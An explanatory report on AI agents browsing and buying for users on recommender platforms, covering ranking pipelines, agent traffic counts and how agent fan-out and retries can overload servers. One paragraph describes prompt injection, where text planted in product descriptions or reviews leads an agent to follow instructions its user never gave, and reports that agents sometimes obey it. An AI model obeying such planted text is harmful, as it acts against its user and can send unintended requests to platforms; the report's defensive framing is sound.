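# AI agents acting for users on recommender platforms: request floods, malicious traffic and protection

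## What changes when an AI agent uses a platform in a person's place?

A recommender platform is an online service that chooses and ranks items for each visitor, such as products, flights, songs, posts or videos. Engineers built these services for people who look at a screen and choose for themselves. Since January 2025, when OpenAI released a preview of its agent Operator, more and more people have been able to delegate both the browsing and the choice. A user's agent is software built on a large language model that carries out a task on a platform for a particular person. It often works through an agentic browser, a web browser that an AI operates for the user, on the user's device or in the cloud. Someone who would once have spent an evening comparing laptops can now type a one-sentence request and approve the purchase afterwards.

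Following a single request through the system is the easiest way to see how much of a platform's design depends on whether a person or an AI agent is using it.

### How a platform answers a request

A request is a message from a client, such as a browser or an app, asking a server for a page, a result or an action. *Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026) recounts that by the 2010s the largest platforms held hundreds of millions of items, too many for any single ranking model to score each time somebody opened a page. When a request calls for recommendations, the platform therefore works in stages. A fast filter gathers candidates, and slower, more accurate models rank them. *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (Zou and Sun, 2025) reviews 228 papers whose methods companies had tested on live users, and lists the usual stages as recall, coarse ranking, fine ranking and re-ranking.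 Platforms use these stages to save time, because a method that needs minutes to answer is impractical, however good its answers.

*An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole cycle for LinkedIn's feed. The system first pulls candidate posts from several sources. A model then predicts how likely the member is to like, comment on or share each post, or to linger on it beyond a set time. The system combines these predictions into one weighted score, sorts the posts by it, and applies some business rules to the sorted list. It processes hundreds of candidates per request in a few hundred milliseconds, and handles tens of thousands of requests a second for 1.2 billion members.

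Each post shown to a member becomes a training example, labelled with the member's response. The engineers keep only a random tenth of the examples without a click, because most posts get none. The model trains on new examples every day, so what members do today helps determine the order of the posts they see tomorrow. The ranker also uses each post's popularity among other members, so one member's behaviour affects other members' feeds.

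*DEGR* (2026), a paper on the re-ranking stage, explains that a browsing session contains several requests and that, in industrial systems, each one triggers the full recommendation pipeline. What a platform gets in return for this computation depends on its business. Zou and Sun distinguish transaction-oriented platforms (shops, travel sites), which aim for purchases and revenue, from content-oriented ones (video, news, music), which aim for clicks, viewing time and return visits.

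### How an agent works its way through a site

An agent can use a platform through an API, a channel through which programs exchange structured data, if the platform offers one. Otherwise it can use the same pages as everybody else. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes training the model behind Operator to use the buttons, menus and text fields that people see, so that it needed no special access. The model works in a loop that doesn't require the platform's cooperation. It receives a screenshot, reasons about the next step, moves a virtual mouse or types, and then receives a new screenshot showing the result.

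The documentation for Anthropic's *Browser use tool* describes such a loop in more detail. The model, Claude, requests a page, and the browser returns a text outline in which every link, button and field has a reference number. To run a search, for example, Claude sends three commands together to click the search field, type the query and press Enter. It then reads the results page, and the cycle repeats until Claude answers the user. Anthropic advises developers to use the outline where they can, because it often costs less to process than a screenshot, and to keep screenshots for maps, videos and other content the outline omits. The developer chooses where the browser runs, and the sites Claude visits receive that machine's network identity.

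An agent can also be attacked through what it reads. In prompt injection, someone places text where an agent will read it, such as in a product description or a review, to make the agent follow instructions that didn't come from its user. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude sometimes follows such text even when it conflicts with the user's request. Anthropic trains the model to resist and runs classifiers on whatever the browser returns. Under the rule in OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use*, page text, emails and documents are untrusted input, and only the user's direct instructions count as permission. That rule is right, but the model has to apply it and sometimes won't. A platform may therefore receive a harmful request that the agent's user did not intend.

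### Whose agent it is

Much of the research on "agents" and recommendation is about language models that platforms build into their own recommenders, rather than agents that act for users. Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus is an example of a platform's own AI. A platform can log, slow down or redesign its own system. It doesn't have that control over a user's agent, which someone else wrote and which is supposed to serve the shopper, even against the shop's interests.

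A user's agent also differs from a crawler, a program that collects pages in bulk for an index or for training. OpenAI's public list of the names its software uses when visiting websites separates the two. GPTBot gathers pages that may go into training, OAI-SearchBot gathers them for search results, and ChatGPT-User visits a page because a user has asked for something. Websites have long managed crawlers with robots.txt, a file that lists the pages automated visitors should leave alone. OpenAI says these rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User because a person initiated the visit. Its documentation used to promise that ChatGPT-User would follow them, but the company removed that wording on 9 December 2025, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. Google's user-triggered fetchers also "generally ignore robots.txt rules". Since March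 2026, these fetchers have included Google-Agent, the name for agents that browse and act at a user's request from Google's own servers, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Adds Google-Agent User Agent* (2026).

### A definition, and one laptop

Aixin Sun, a computer scientist at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and one of the two authors of the survey above, has put the new situation into a formula. Sun (2026), in *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents*, starts from the ordinary task:

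```
⟨ u, t, (U × I)≤t, s(I≤t) ⟩  →  R_t^u
```

Here u is a user and t the moment of the request. U × I stands for the recorded interactions between all users and all items up to that moment, and s for the conditions that narrow the available items, such as a price range. The output R is a ranked list for that user. With agents the task becomes:

```
⟨ e, t, g_t, ((U ∪ A) × I)≤t, s(I≤t, g_t) ⟩  →  R_t^e
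```

The requester is now e, which is either the user u or that user's authorised agent a_u. The history covers the set of agents A as well as the set of users. A new term, g_t, represents an explicit goal, which an agent supplies when it connects through an API. A person browsing rarely states a goal, so the platform has to infer it from behaviour.

Suppose a woman wants a light laptop with a long battery life and has about 1,000 dollars. Her agent turns this into a goal that a program can check: under 1.2 kg, at least 16 hours of battery, below 1,000 dollars. It sends the goal to three shops. Each shop p runs its own pipeline over its own stock and returns its own list, R_p,t. The agent then does something that none of the shops can do, and merges the lists:

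```
R̃_t = f_a_u( {R_p,t for every platform p}, g_t, h_t^cross )
```

The function f is whatever method the agent uses to combine and rank. The last term, h_t^cross, is what the agent knows about her from all the platforms she uses, for example that she returned a laptop last year because the keyboard was cramped. Suppose the first shop offers a suitable laptop for 980 dollars, the second offers the same one for 940, and the third offers a 1.3 kg model. The agent rejects the third because of its weight, recognizes that the first two are the same product, and proposes the cheaper offer, which she approves. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026), an economic model of AI shopping, calls this delegation, as opposed to assistance, where the AI helps compare products but the person still chooses.

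The first shop ran its full pipeline and earned nothing. The second made a sale, but its records contain little of the hesitation and comparison from which it would normally learn what the user likes. Neither shop knows what the other offered. Layout, expiring offers and other usual means of persuasion also work less well on a program that reads data fields. Sun expects platforms to respond by trying to infer from g_t what the agent knows about its user.

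The user may also lose out, because the agent optimises for an approximation of what they want. In Sun's example, a user asks for "a reliable laptop for work" and gets the cheapest machine with decent reviews, because the request didn't mention weight, look or brand.

The definition makes two simplifying assumptions. Sun assumes that each user has at most one agent, but concedes in a footnote that people may authorise several, even on the same platform. Sun's notation also presupposes that the platform knows whether e is the person or the agent. But an agent that clicks through the ordinary pages under the user's login doesn't identify itself as an agent, its goal can stay as hidden as a human's, and its actions are logged alongside the user's own.

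### What people are likely to hand over

Sun confines the definition to transaction-oriented platforms, on the ground that nobody can have a song enjoyed on their behalf. Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are We Recommending To?*, all five of them at the streaming company Spotify, draw the line less sharply. They place decisions on a "delegation spectrum" according to how far a person can spell out the preference beforehand, how far a machine can check the result, and how much is at stake if it goes wrong. An agent can verify a battery's voltage but not that a novel will move its reader. Their eight examples, in approximate order of delegability, are these:

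| Task | Preference can be spelled out | Result can be checked | Stakes | Delegation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reorder the usual printer paper | High | High | Low | Full |
| Book a nonstop round trip under 500 dollars | High | High | Low | High |
| Pick a family health-insurance plan | Medium | Medium | High | Medium to high |
| Morning briefing on AI policy | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
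| Something to watch tonight | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| A gift for a sister's birthday | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Plan a honeymoon in Japan | Low | Low | High | Minimal |
| A dress for a summer wedding | Low | Low | Low | Minimal |

The ratings don't quite follow the stated rule. Higher stakes should mean more human involvement, yet the insurance plan ranks above the morning briefing, which has much lower stakes and the same scores on the other two factors. The dress and the evening's viewing have identical scores but different ranks. The ratings are therefore an informed guess about what people will delegate, with no measurements behind them. They are still a sensible starting point, and they suggest that agents will make the purchase itself on shopping and travel sites, while on media platforms they will mostly filter and shortlist options for a person who makes the final choice.

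An early design for that filtering role is *InstructAgent*, which Xu, Ning and colleagues (2025) proposed as a "shield" between the user and the platform. The platform sends its ranked list, and the agent reorders it before the person sees it. A parser reads the user's written instruction, draws on the language model's own knowledge of the subject, and decides whether to look anything up. A reranker then uses that knowledge, the user's history and the item descriptions to produce a new order. Because language models invent things, a final check compares the new list with the original and runs the reranker again if the items don't match. A more elaborate version, Instruct²Agent, adds a memory. It builds a profile from the user's past choices and reviews, without using other people's behaviour, and picks out the parts relevant to the current instruction.

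Xu and colleagues tested both versions on data from Amazon (books, and films and television), Goodreads and Yelp. Each test list held one item the user had chosen and nine drawn at random. The version with memory scored 16.6% better on average than its closest competitor. On the Amazon books data, it put the right item first in 35.1% of lists, compared with 30.7% for EasyRec, the best rival method on that data, and 10% expected by chance. It also filtered out planted advertisements better than its rivals did.

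These are offline results on an easy version of the problem, in which each list had one good item and nine that didn't belong. On a real platform, all of the top ten would be plausible. A language model also wrote the users' instructions from their reviews, although the researchers screened out instructions that gave the answer away. The experiment supports the claim that a user's agent can improve on a list it receives, but it doesn't show what happens to a platform when agents start requesting lists themselves.

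### Four assumptions that stop holding

People get tired of searching, which limits how many requests they send to a platform. A person planning a party might call two caterers about a guest's food allergy and then settle, while an agent could ask every caterer in the listing. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026) describes this kind of delegation as a fall in search costs. Buyers avoid bad matches, but the platform pays for the extra lookups. An agent stops when it meets its goal or reaches a limit somebody has set, and that limit may have nothing to do with the site being searched. The sample code in Anthropic's *Computer use tool* stops after ten rounds by default, and the stated purpose is to spare the developer an unexpected bill. Agents can cause denial of service without anybody intending it, if their requests exhaust the servers' resources and legitimate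 users can no longer use the service.

Early recommenders relied on clicks as evidence of a user's taste. Around 2011 and 2012, YouTube moved to watch time, partly because misleading thumbnails had been drawing clicks to videos that didn't merit them. According to Gamba and colleagues, the wider field had by then settled on behaviour as its evidence of preference, since behaviour is plentiful and shows what people do instead of what they say. Whether watch time tracks satisfaction is an open question even for humans. With an agent, the inference from behaviour to preference fails more basically, because the agent may open twenty product pages only to read each product's weight. If a page stays open while the model computes its next step, a system like LinkedIn's, which counts a long time on a page as a sign of interest, could record processing time as interest. Since the log is also the training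 data, such records could distort what other people see.

The third assumption is that each account represents one person. LinkedIn's ranker reads up to a thousand posts from a member's history, along with how the member responded to each, and treats them as one individual's record. Once an agent shares the login, that record combines the activity of a person and one or more programs. Network addresses are no better for identifying the user, because an agent that runs in the cloud connects from its provider's machines, as do the agents of many other customers. The assumption can also fail when one party controls many accounts or identities. This is called a Sybil attack, and it defeats the limits that platforms set per account, including those on reviews, votes, free trials and requests per minute.

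Last, site operators long treated automation itself as a warning sign. A visitor that behaved like a script was probably there to scrape, spam or buy up tickets, and the site could block it without losing a customer. *Moving past bots vs. humans*, published in April 2026 by Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, describes how the signs of a human visitor have shifted. Its examples are a chief executive whose browser summarises the news and an enthusiast who automates the booking of concert tickets that go on sale at night. A site would want to keep both as customers, even though the enthusiast's activity looks much like a ticket tout's from the server.

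## How much traffic do users' agents send, and what do they do?

In the most direct count so far, one in 500 website visitors was an AI agent browsing for a person. *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)* (Packer, 2026) bases this figure on 9.8 million visitors over 30 days, using a detection service that Packer's own firm sells. Other headlines from 2026 put "AI agent" traffic at 25 billion requests in a quarter, or "agent traffic" at more than half of the internet. These figures differ so much mainly because the firms behind them count different things.

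### What the 25 billion requests were

DataDome sells protection against bots, meaning automated visitors of any kind. Its network received nearly 25 billion AI agent requests in the third quarter of 2026, 41.5% more than in the second, according to *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026). DataDome's *The AI Traffic Report Q2 2026* (2026) gives the second-quarter total as 17.7 billion, 45% more than in the first.

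DataDome also counts crawlers as AI agents. Two of Meta's crawlers, Meta-ExternalAgent and Meta-WebIndexer, sent 12.4 billion of the requests, or 49.7%. Agentic browsers, a separate category in the same data, sent 12.5 million requests in August and 58.2 million in September. ChatGPT's cloud browser sent 27.4 million of the September requests (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI agent traffic surges as security systems struggle to detect impostors*). Another 19.5 million came from Muse, Meta's new personal agent, which runs a browser in the cloud. DataDome tracked Muse for only the last nine days of the month.

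Dividing the quarter's total evenly over three months gives a rough idea of the agentic browsers' share:

```
whole quarter:                12.4 billion ÷ 0.497       ≈  24.95 billion
average month:                24.95 billion ÷ 3          ≈  8.3 billion
agentic browsers, August:     12.5 million ÷ 8.3 billion ≈  0.15%
agentic browsers, September:  58.2 million ÷ 8.3 billion ≈  0.7%
```

September was probably busier than the average month, which would put the true share at a little under 0.7%. We can therefore learn almost nothing about users' agents from the 41.5% rise. DataDome's total grew by about 7.3 billion requests from one quarter to the next, while agentic browsers added 46 million between August and September.

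This arithmetic leaves out many other requests made for particular people. Fetchers such as OpenAI's ChatGPT-User usually read a page so that the model can answer somebody's question, without clicking or buying anything. HUMAN Security, a competitor of DataDome, classes ChatGPT-User as a scraper and reserves "agent" for software that acts on a site. PPC Land reports that, by this definition, agents made up 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in December 2025, compared with 24% for scrapers and 74% for training crawlers. So the share of AI traffic that serves individual users is one or two percent if only agents are counted, and at most about a quarter if all scrapers are included.

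### Other things called AI traffic

Figures from Akamai, which delivers and protects websites for large companies, show how easily growth in AI bot traffic can be confused with growth in all bot traffic. Muncaster (2026), describing Akamai's September 2026 report in *AI Drives Surge in Bot and API Threats*, writes that AI helped drive a 300% increase in bot traffic in 2025. But Akamai's November 2025 announcement gives the 300% increase for AI bots alone, and puts them at nearly 1% of the bot traffic on its platform. If AI bot traffic quadrupled to reach 1% of all bot traffic, it added only about three quarters of one percent to the total.

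The AI bots that Akamai detects are also mostly crawlers. Akamai (2025) recognises them by how they identify themselves and by technical traces. Of the six largest by volume in an infographic from Akamai (2025), only ChatGPT-User visits pages at a user's request, and Akamai (2026) reports that training crawlers were the biggest category throughout 2025. The infographic also shows more than 25 billion AI bot requests to commerce sites, with retail accounting for 75% of the detections there. Probably very little of this traffic comes from users' shopping agents.

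Cloudflare defines agent traffic most broadly. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear write in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that "agent traffic" has crossed a historic threshold because more than half of internet traffic is now non-human. That definition groups search indexers, price scrapers and attack scripts with an AI agent that books a person's travel. Bots made 57.6% of web requests in June 2026 on Cloudflare's public tracker, Radar, according to IBM's *The web's top user?*. Among the crawlers that Cloudflare can identify by purpose, 52% of requests were for training and over 36% came from crawlers with mixed purposes. Packer notes that the bot share on Radar drops to 39% for requests for JSON, a data format that a page's scripts often load. Much of the bot traffic therefore seems to come from simple programs that download pages without running their scripts.

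Adobe (2026) defines AI traffic as visits by people who reach a site from an AI tool, for instance by following a link in a chatbot's answer. This traffic rose 62% for retail and 119% for travel in the year to July 2026. These visitors are human, so a retailer can't use the figure to forecast load from agents.

| Measured by | What it counts | Figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DataDome, in Pogorelec | Crawlers, fetchers and agentic browsers | Nearly 25 billion requests, third quarter of 2026 |
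| DataDome, in Pogorelec | Agentic browsers only | 58.2 million requests, September 2026 |
| HUMAN Security, in PPC Land | Agents that act on a site | 1.7% of AI-driven traffic, December 2025 |
| Akamai | AI bots, mostly crawlers | Nearly 1% of bot traffic, November 2025 |
| Cloudflare, in IBM | All bots | 57.6% of web requests, June 2026 |
| Packer | AI assistants operating a real browser | 0.2% of visitors, November 2026 |
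| Adobe | People arriving from AI tools | Up 62% in retail in a year, July 2026 |

### How fast agent traffic is growing

HUMAN Security's monthly series is the most useful for measuring growth, because it covers only agents that take actions. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports that these agents' traffic in October 2026 was 2.6 times its September level and roughly eight times its August level. DataDome's figures for agentic browsers rose 4.7-fold over the same two months, and tripled even without Muse.

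Muse accounts for much of the increase. Meta launched it in the United States on 8 September, and by 21 October more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set it up, about a quarter of whom used it on any given day. It sent 59% of the agent requests that HUMAN saw in October. The share from Perplexity's browser Comet fell from 40.7% in August to 3.6% in October. Total agent requests grew eightfold over the same period, so Comet's actual traffic fell by about 30%.

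Growth has come in bursts that follow product launches. HUMAN linked an earlier surge to the release of ChatGPT Agent and Comet in July 2025, but agent traffic dipped in May 2026, when Comet's fell by 6.8% and that of OpenAI's browser Atlas by 9.2% (PPC Land). Annual growth rates are high partly because there was so little agent traffic to begin with. Fortune (2026) cites HUMAN's figure of 7,851% growth in a year, about an 80-fold increase, but in early 2025 most of this traffic came from open-source agents that developers were testing.

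Clarity, Microsoft's free analytics tool, recorded a similar rise. *Agents act, LLMs recommend, People browse* (Naghdy, 2026) reports that weekly agent sessions nearly doubled in three weeks, to almost 2 million. Packer calculates that the study's 5.2 million sessions, spread across 230,511 sites, average 23 per site, or less than one a day. Packer also warns that extrapolating from such early growth can produce absurd predictions.

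### What the agents do

Users' agents mostly read. Cequence, another security firm, examined 281,627 agent visits to sites in five industries in mid-October 2026. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the agent was reading pages or comparing products in 85% of them. About one visit in seven, or some 40,000, involved booking, buying, signing in or managing an account.

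HUMAN reports that 85% of agents' requests in October went to product and search pages and 1.9% to checkout pages. In the August edition of HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026), the shares were 80% for product and search pages, 7.1% for account pages, 5.5% for logging in and 2.1% for checkout. The checkout share fell slightly between August and October, but total traffic grew eightfold, so the number of checkout requests rose about sevenfold.

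According to the August edition, online shops received 46% of the traffic, media sites 36.2%, travel sites 16.3%, and streaming and gaming together 0.3%. This fits the Spotify researchers' guess that people will let agents buy printer paper and book flights sooner than they let them choose what to watch in the evening. The support is weak because the split also depends on which companies buy HUMAN's product.

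DataDome found that 8.9% of requests in a sample of Muse's traffic reached pages it considers sensitive, such as logins, payment, account creation, shopping carts and forms. Forms made up 81% of these, or about 7.2% of all sampled requests, and the other sensitive pages made up the remaining 1.7%. Muse sent 29.1 million requests in its first 12 days of full availability, so if the sample is typical, roughly 2.6 million went to sensitive pages. These weren't necessarily purchases, since a form may be only an enquiry or a newsletter sign-up.

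Clarity's checkout figure and HUMAN's can both be right, because Clarity counts sessions rather than requests, and a session may contain many requests. *Checkout appears in 25% of AI agent sessions vs 15% for humans* (Rijo, 2026) reports that checkout appeared in 25.21% of agent sessions, against 14.65% of human ones. If agents made four visits of 13 requests each and only one request opened the checkout, checkout would appear in 25% of sessions but in 1.9% of requests (one out of 52).

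Rijo calculates that Clarity's published percentages imply about 1.2 million sessions, not the 5.2 million in the headline, and asks whether a site owner can tell if the agent or the person pressed the button. Reaching the checkout also doesn't mean that an agent bought anything. Microsoft Clarity's *What AI Agents Did on Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026* (2026) describes agents placing orders as well as browsing, but *Nur jeder 500. Shopbesuch eines KI-Agenten führt zu einem erfassten Kauf* (Halm, 2026) reports that only one agent visit in 500 led to a recorded purchase during that shopping week. This count may miss purchases by people who let an agent compare prices and then buy on a phone.

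### How far to trust the counts

Nearly all these firms sell protection against bots, so they benefit from reporting alarming numbers. HUMAN's August report, for example, ends by inviting readers to book a demonstration. Packer's finding that there are hardly any agents is somewhat more credible, because a seller of agent detection has little to gain from reporting it.

Each firm also measures traffic only at its own customers' sites. *DataDome says bad bot traffic jumped 124%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that DataDome has more than 75,000 customer sites. Packer's service has a few dozen clients. Packer concedes that sites tend to sign up for such services because they already have trouble with bots, which raises the measured bot share. Averages also hide large differences between sites in the share of traffic from agents. At one DataDome customer, AI agents, as DataDome broadly defines them,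 made up 9.75% of all traffic over 30 days, according to TechIntelPro.

The error from agents that nobody recognises is the hardest to measure. An agent that works through an ordinary browser needn't use any of the published bot names. Cequence found one such stream at a large telecom carrier, where it grew within three weeks from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000, all presented as coming from a normal desktop browser. Only an unusually abrupt browser update revealed it. False names can also inflate a count. In one week in October, password thieves using a popular agent's name made more visits to a single marketplace than all the genuine agents in Cequence's sample.

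Agents would be a small share of visitors even if they were heavily undercounted. If Packer's service missed nine agents out of ten, the true figure would be 2% of visitors instead of 0.2%. The autumn growth is also well supported, because HUMAN and DataDome have different customers and both saw agent traffic at least triple between August and September. It is less certain that agents mostly read, because hidden agents may behave differently from visible ones. The disguised agents at the telecom carrier were signing in, reviewing bills and adding devices to carts. If many hidden agents do the same, more than one in seven agents act on accounts.

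## How can honest agents overload a platform?

Users' agents may be only one visitor in 500, but they can cause a larger share of the load, because an agent can send hundreds of requests for a task on which a person would spend ten. The number of requests that one instruction produces is called its fan-out. If the total number of requests exceeds what the servers can answer in time, the result is a request flood, even if every agent is doing what its user wanted.

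### From one typed line to 215,000 requests

Fan-out usually begins when a task has many combinations to check. In *Using Ai to Book My Weekly Super commute* (2026), a commuter who flies between Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area every week describes choosing among four airport combinations, two outbound days and two return days. That makes 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 round trips to price for each week, or 128 for eight weeks. The commuter used to search Google Flights by hand, and now types one line into Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. A person searching by hand will probably skip most of the 128, which a program has no reason to do.

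Each search may then lead to many more requests. Metasearch sites such as Kayak and Skyscanner compare fares by forwarding a traveller's query to many sellers. Mark Lenahan, a consultant interviewed by Semyvolos in *Look-to-Book Explosion in Aviation*, says that one query may go to five, ten or fifteen online travel agencies. Each agency draws on its own mix of suppliers, so a single search can turn into dozens or even hundreds of requests. If each search goes to ten agencies and no further, the commuter's 128 searches become 1,280 requests.

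Agents can also repeat a search over time. In *Look-to-book and the end of the old travel tech architecture*, Burke, an executive at the flight-data company OAG, gives the example of a standing instruction to watch for a deal under 600 euros. If an agent repeated the 1,280 requests every hour for a week, it would cause 1,280 × 24 × 7 = 215,040 requests. This is a bad case, in which nobody reuses an earlier answer and the agent prices every trip again each time. But each step is reasonable for somebody who wants a cheap flight.

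### Why delay explodes near capacity

Suppose a platform has a million users who each make 10 searches a day. Then 10% of them hand the job to agents that make 500 a day:

```
people only:   1,000,000 × 10                =  10 million a day  ≈  116 a second
with agents:   900,000 × 10 + 100,000 × 500  =  59 million a day  ≈  683 a second
```

The agents now send 85% of the traffic. The numbers are invented, but 500 is within the range the industry discusses. Sebastien Gibergues is a consultant who used to run digital search at the travel-technology company Amadeus. He expects an assistant to replace a user's 10 daily searches with 100 or perhaps 1,000, according to a September 2025 article in PhocusWire, a travel-technology news site.

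The simplest model in queueing theory shows what such growth does to waiting times. Let μ be the number of requests a service can answer per second and λ the number that arrive. The average time from a request's arrival to its answer is then

```
1 / (μ − λ)
```

The model assumes a single server that takes requests in order, with random variation in when they arrive and how much work each one needs. For a service that can answer 150 requests a second, it gives these delays:

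| Requests arriving per second | Average time to an answer |
| --- | --- |
| 116 | 29 milliseconds |
| 140 | 100 milliseconds |
| 149 | 1 second |
| 149.9 | 10 seconds |
| 150 or more | No stable average, because the queue keeps growing |

When the load rises 28%, from 116 to 149 requests a second, the delay grows 34-fold. Requests arrive in random clumps, and only the spare capacity, μ − λ, can clear the backlog each clump leaves. When spare capacity falls from 34 requests a second to one, a backlog that would have cleared almost at once lasts until the next clump arrives and adds to it.

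At 683 requests a second, the queue would grow by 533 requests every second. After a minute, about 32,000 requests would be waiting, and a new one would take about three and a half minutes to reach the front. Most people would have given up by then, so this would be denial of service without an attacker. Attackers can also cause it on purpose, as the next section explains. The service reaches its limit when about 6,000 of the million users, or 0.6%, have delegated, which is well below 10%.

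Retries make matters worse. When a request fails, software usually tries again. If each attempt fails with probability f, and the client retries up to r times, the average number of attempts per request is

```
1 + f + f² + … + f^r
```

If a share f of attempts fails and clients retry up to three times, each request leads to an average of 1 + f + f² + f³ attempts. That is 1.11 attempts at a 10% failure rate, 1.88 at 50%, and 4 if everything fails. Even the 11% increase turns 140 requests a second into 155.5, which is more than our example service can handle. More requests then time out, which raises f and causes more retries, so the overload can outlast whatever caused the first failures. Retries also multiply across layers. If an agent tries a failing action four times, and the program it uses makes four attempts each time, the server receives 16 requests. The usual remedy is for clients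 to wait longer after each failure and add a random delay, so that they don't all retry at once.

Even without errors, agents can overload a service by sending their requests at the same time. Suppose 100,000 agents each check a price once an hour. If the checks are spread evenly, they add 28 requests a second, and our service still answers in about a sixth of a second. If the agents all check in the first minute of the hour, they add 1,667 requests a second for that minute, and the service fails although the hourly total is the same. This could happen when a ticket sale opens or when scheduled tasks all start on the hour.

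In PhocusWire's *You thought 20,000 search transactions for one ticket sold was bad*, from March 2025, Gibergues instead expects agents to search around the clock and remove the quiet hours, so airlines will need systems large enough for that load all day. This is only partly convincing. The additional volume costs money, but steady traffic is easier to serve than the same amount squeezed into an evening, because machines that would have stood idle at night can do the work.

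Large platforms also have more than one server, and they can rent more when traffic rises. *Addressing NDC scalability challenges in the leisure market* (2019), a study commissioned by the airlines' trade association IATA, drew on more than 25 interviews with airlines, sellers and their suppliers. Most said they were comfortable that their systems could grow, and they considered cost by far the most significant challenge. A flood of requests from honest agents is therefore mainly an expense for a company that can buy capacity. A small site with a fixed server is closer to the queueing example.

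### Why a live price costs more than a stored page

A web server can build the page for a news article once, keep it in a cache (a store of ready answers) and give the same copy to every later reader, so each extra reader adds very little work. Burke contrasts this with an airline fare, which depends on the route, the dates, the fare class, the place of sale and sometimes the customer. Fares also change as seats sell, so a stored fare starts to go out of date immediately. If the airline has tailored the offer to one traveller, the stored copy is no use to anyone else.

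Personalised recommendations have the same weakness. LinkedIn can't reuse one member's ranked feed for another, and an agent that reloads the feed to look for new posts makes the platform rank the posts again.

Airlines have also been increasing the work needed to answer each search. Many now use New Distribution Capability (NDC), an IATA data standard that lets an airline build its own offers and send them to sellers. Accelya, which sells software for this, explains in *Scaling Smarter* that one search may require the system to check availability, prices, bundles, extras and the rules for a particular sales channel before it can build an offer. Burke reports that a single NDC response can reach 5 megabytes.

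NDC also shifted search work to airlines. Much of it previously fell on global distribution systems, the intermediaries such as Amadeus, Sabre and Travelport that connect airlines with travel agents. Steve Clagg, a consultant writing in Business Travel News, points out that the airline now pays for every query, even if nobody buys. AI agents are arriving just as searches become more expensive to answer and the results harder to reuse, though they did not cause these changes.

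### Look-to-book ratios

Travel is the best-documented case because the industry has long tracked its look-to-book ratio, the number of searches a seller answers per booking. PhocusWire's September 2025 article puts the ratio at around 10 to 1 in the 1990s. Burke estimates 100 to 200 searches per ticket by 2005, and about ten times as many once metasearch sites sent each query to many sellers. The estimate for mid-2026 is 10,000 to 20,000.

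Burke attributes the latest tenfold rise to features that travellers like, such as calendars that show fares for a whole month. One such calendar can take roughly 450 calls to an airline's systems. That is about the number of round trips it has to price, since a 30-day month has 435 possible pairs of a departure date and a later return date, and a 31-day month has 465.

Burke's estimates are rough. They come from two published sources, checked against OAG's own experience, and Burke says they are "not meant to be taken literally". The 2019 IATA study is more reliable, although it is based on what companies told an interviewer. It found ratios of 100 to 300 on airlines' own websites, and at least 1,000 but more commonly above 10,000 for online agencies and metasearch sites. So part of the industry had already reached Burke's 2026 level more than three years before ChatGPT existed. Users' agents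 can't have caused that, and comparing the two sources gives no sign that they have raised the ratio much since.

In October 2025 IATA returned to the subject with a white paper prepared with 14 airlines, 11 technology providers and 8 sellers, according to IATA's *Look-to-Book* (2025). *Toward a more efficient online shopping search* (Newton, 2025), an article in IATA's magazine, reports the white paper's figures that leading technology providers handle between 3 and 13 billion requests a day and that a large metasearch engine can reach 100 billion. Smith (2026), in *Amadeus Has an Answer for AI's Infinite Search Problem*, reports that Amadeus handles about 150,000 transactions a second, or 13 billion a day, which matches the top of the range for technology providers.

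DataDome saw 58.2 million requests from agentic browsers in September 2026, less than a thousandth of what one large metasearch engine may handle in a day. Each agent request may trigger many more behind the page, but even if each became a hundred, the month's total would be about 6% of the metasearch engine's requests for that one day.

Olivier Hours, IATA's head of distribution strategy, told Newton that the current ratio, which IATA estimates at tens of thousands to one, is unsustainable. Hours blames a lack of transparency, because customers are never sure they have found the best deal and sellers show every possible offer to prove they have searched thoroughly. Agents fit this explanation because they let doubtful customers keep searching with almost no effort.

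### The forecast of 200,000 to one

The most widely repeated number in this debate, 200,000 searches per ticket, is a forecast. In March 2025 Gibergues wrote that AI assistants could push the ratio beyond that level "as early as this year". The forecast missed that date, since Burke, writing more than a year later, still puts the ratio at 10,000 to 20,000. Burke again expects it to reach up to 200,000 as early as the current year, and thinks even two million would be only the middle of a plausible range by 2030.

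The nearly identical figures from Amadeus and Sabre may well not be independent, though Burke treats them as such and finds the agreement reassuring. Gibergues had already left Amadeus when the article appeared, and Sabre published its numbers several months later, in late 2025.

If each person makes 10 searches a day, each agent makes 1,000, and the number of bookings stays the same, about 9% of users would have to delegate to agents for the average number of searches per booking to rise tenfold. If each agent makes only 100 searches a day, every user would have to delegate. Packer measured agents at one visitor in 500. At that share, the average would rise by 20% if each agent made 1,000 searches a day and by 2% if each made 100. The forecast ratio of 200,000 is therefore possible, but it requires either far more agents than there are now or agents that search far more than 1,000 times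 a day.

The only measured recent trend is a fall in the look-to-book ratio. Accelya reports that sales through NDC on its platform grew faster than searches in the first quarter of 2026. Accelya sells a product for controlling look-to-book ratios, and its customers may not be typical. Sales may also have risen because airlines are moving bookings to NDC from older channels. Other companies report increases in the ratio. An executive at Travelport told PhocusWire in mid-2026 that its ratios and hosting costs were "skyrocketing", but the article gives no numbers for either.

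| Figure | From | What kind of figure it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 to 300 searches per booking on airlines' own sites | IATA, 2019 | Interviews with companies |
| Commonly above 10,000 at online agencies and metasearch sites | IATA, 2019 | Interviews with companies |
| Tens of thousands | Newton, 2025 | IATA's estimate |
| 10,000 to 20,000 | Burke, 2026 | Rough estimate |
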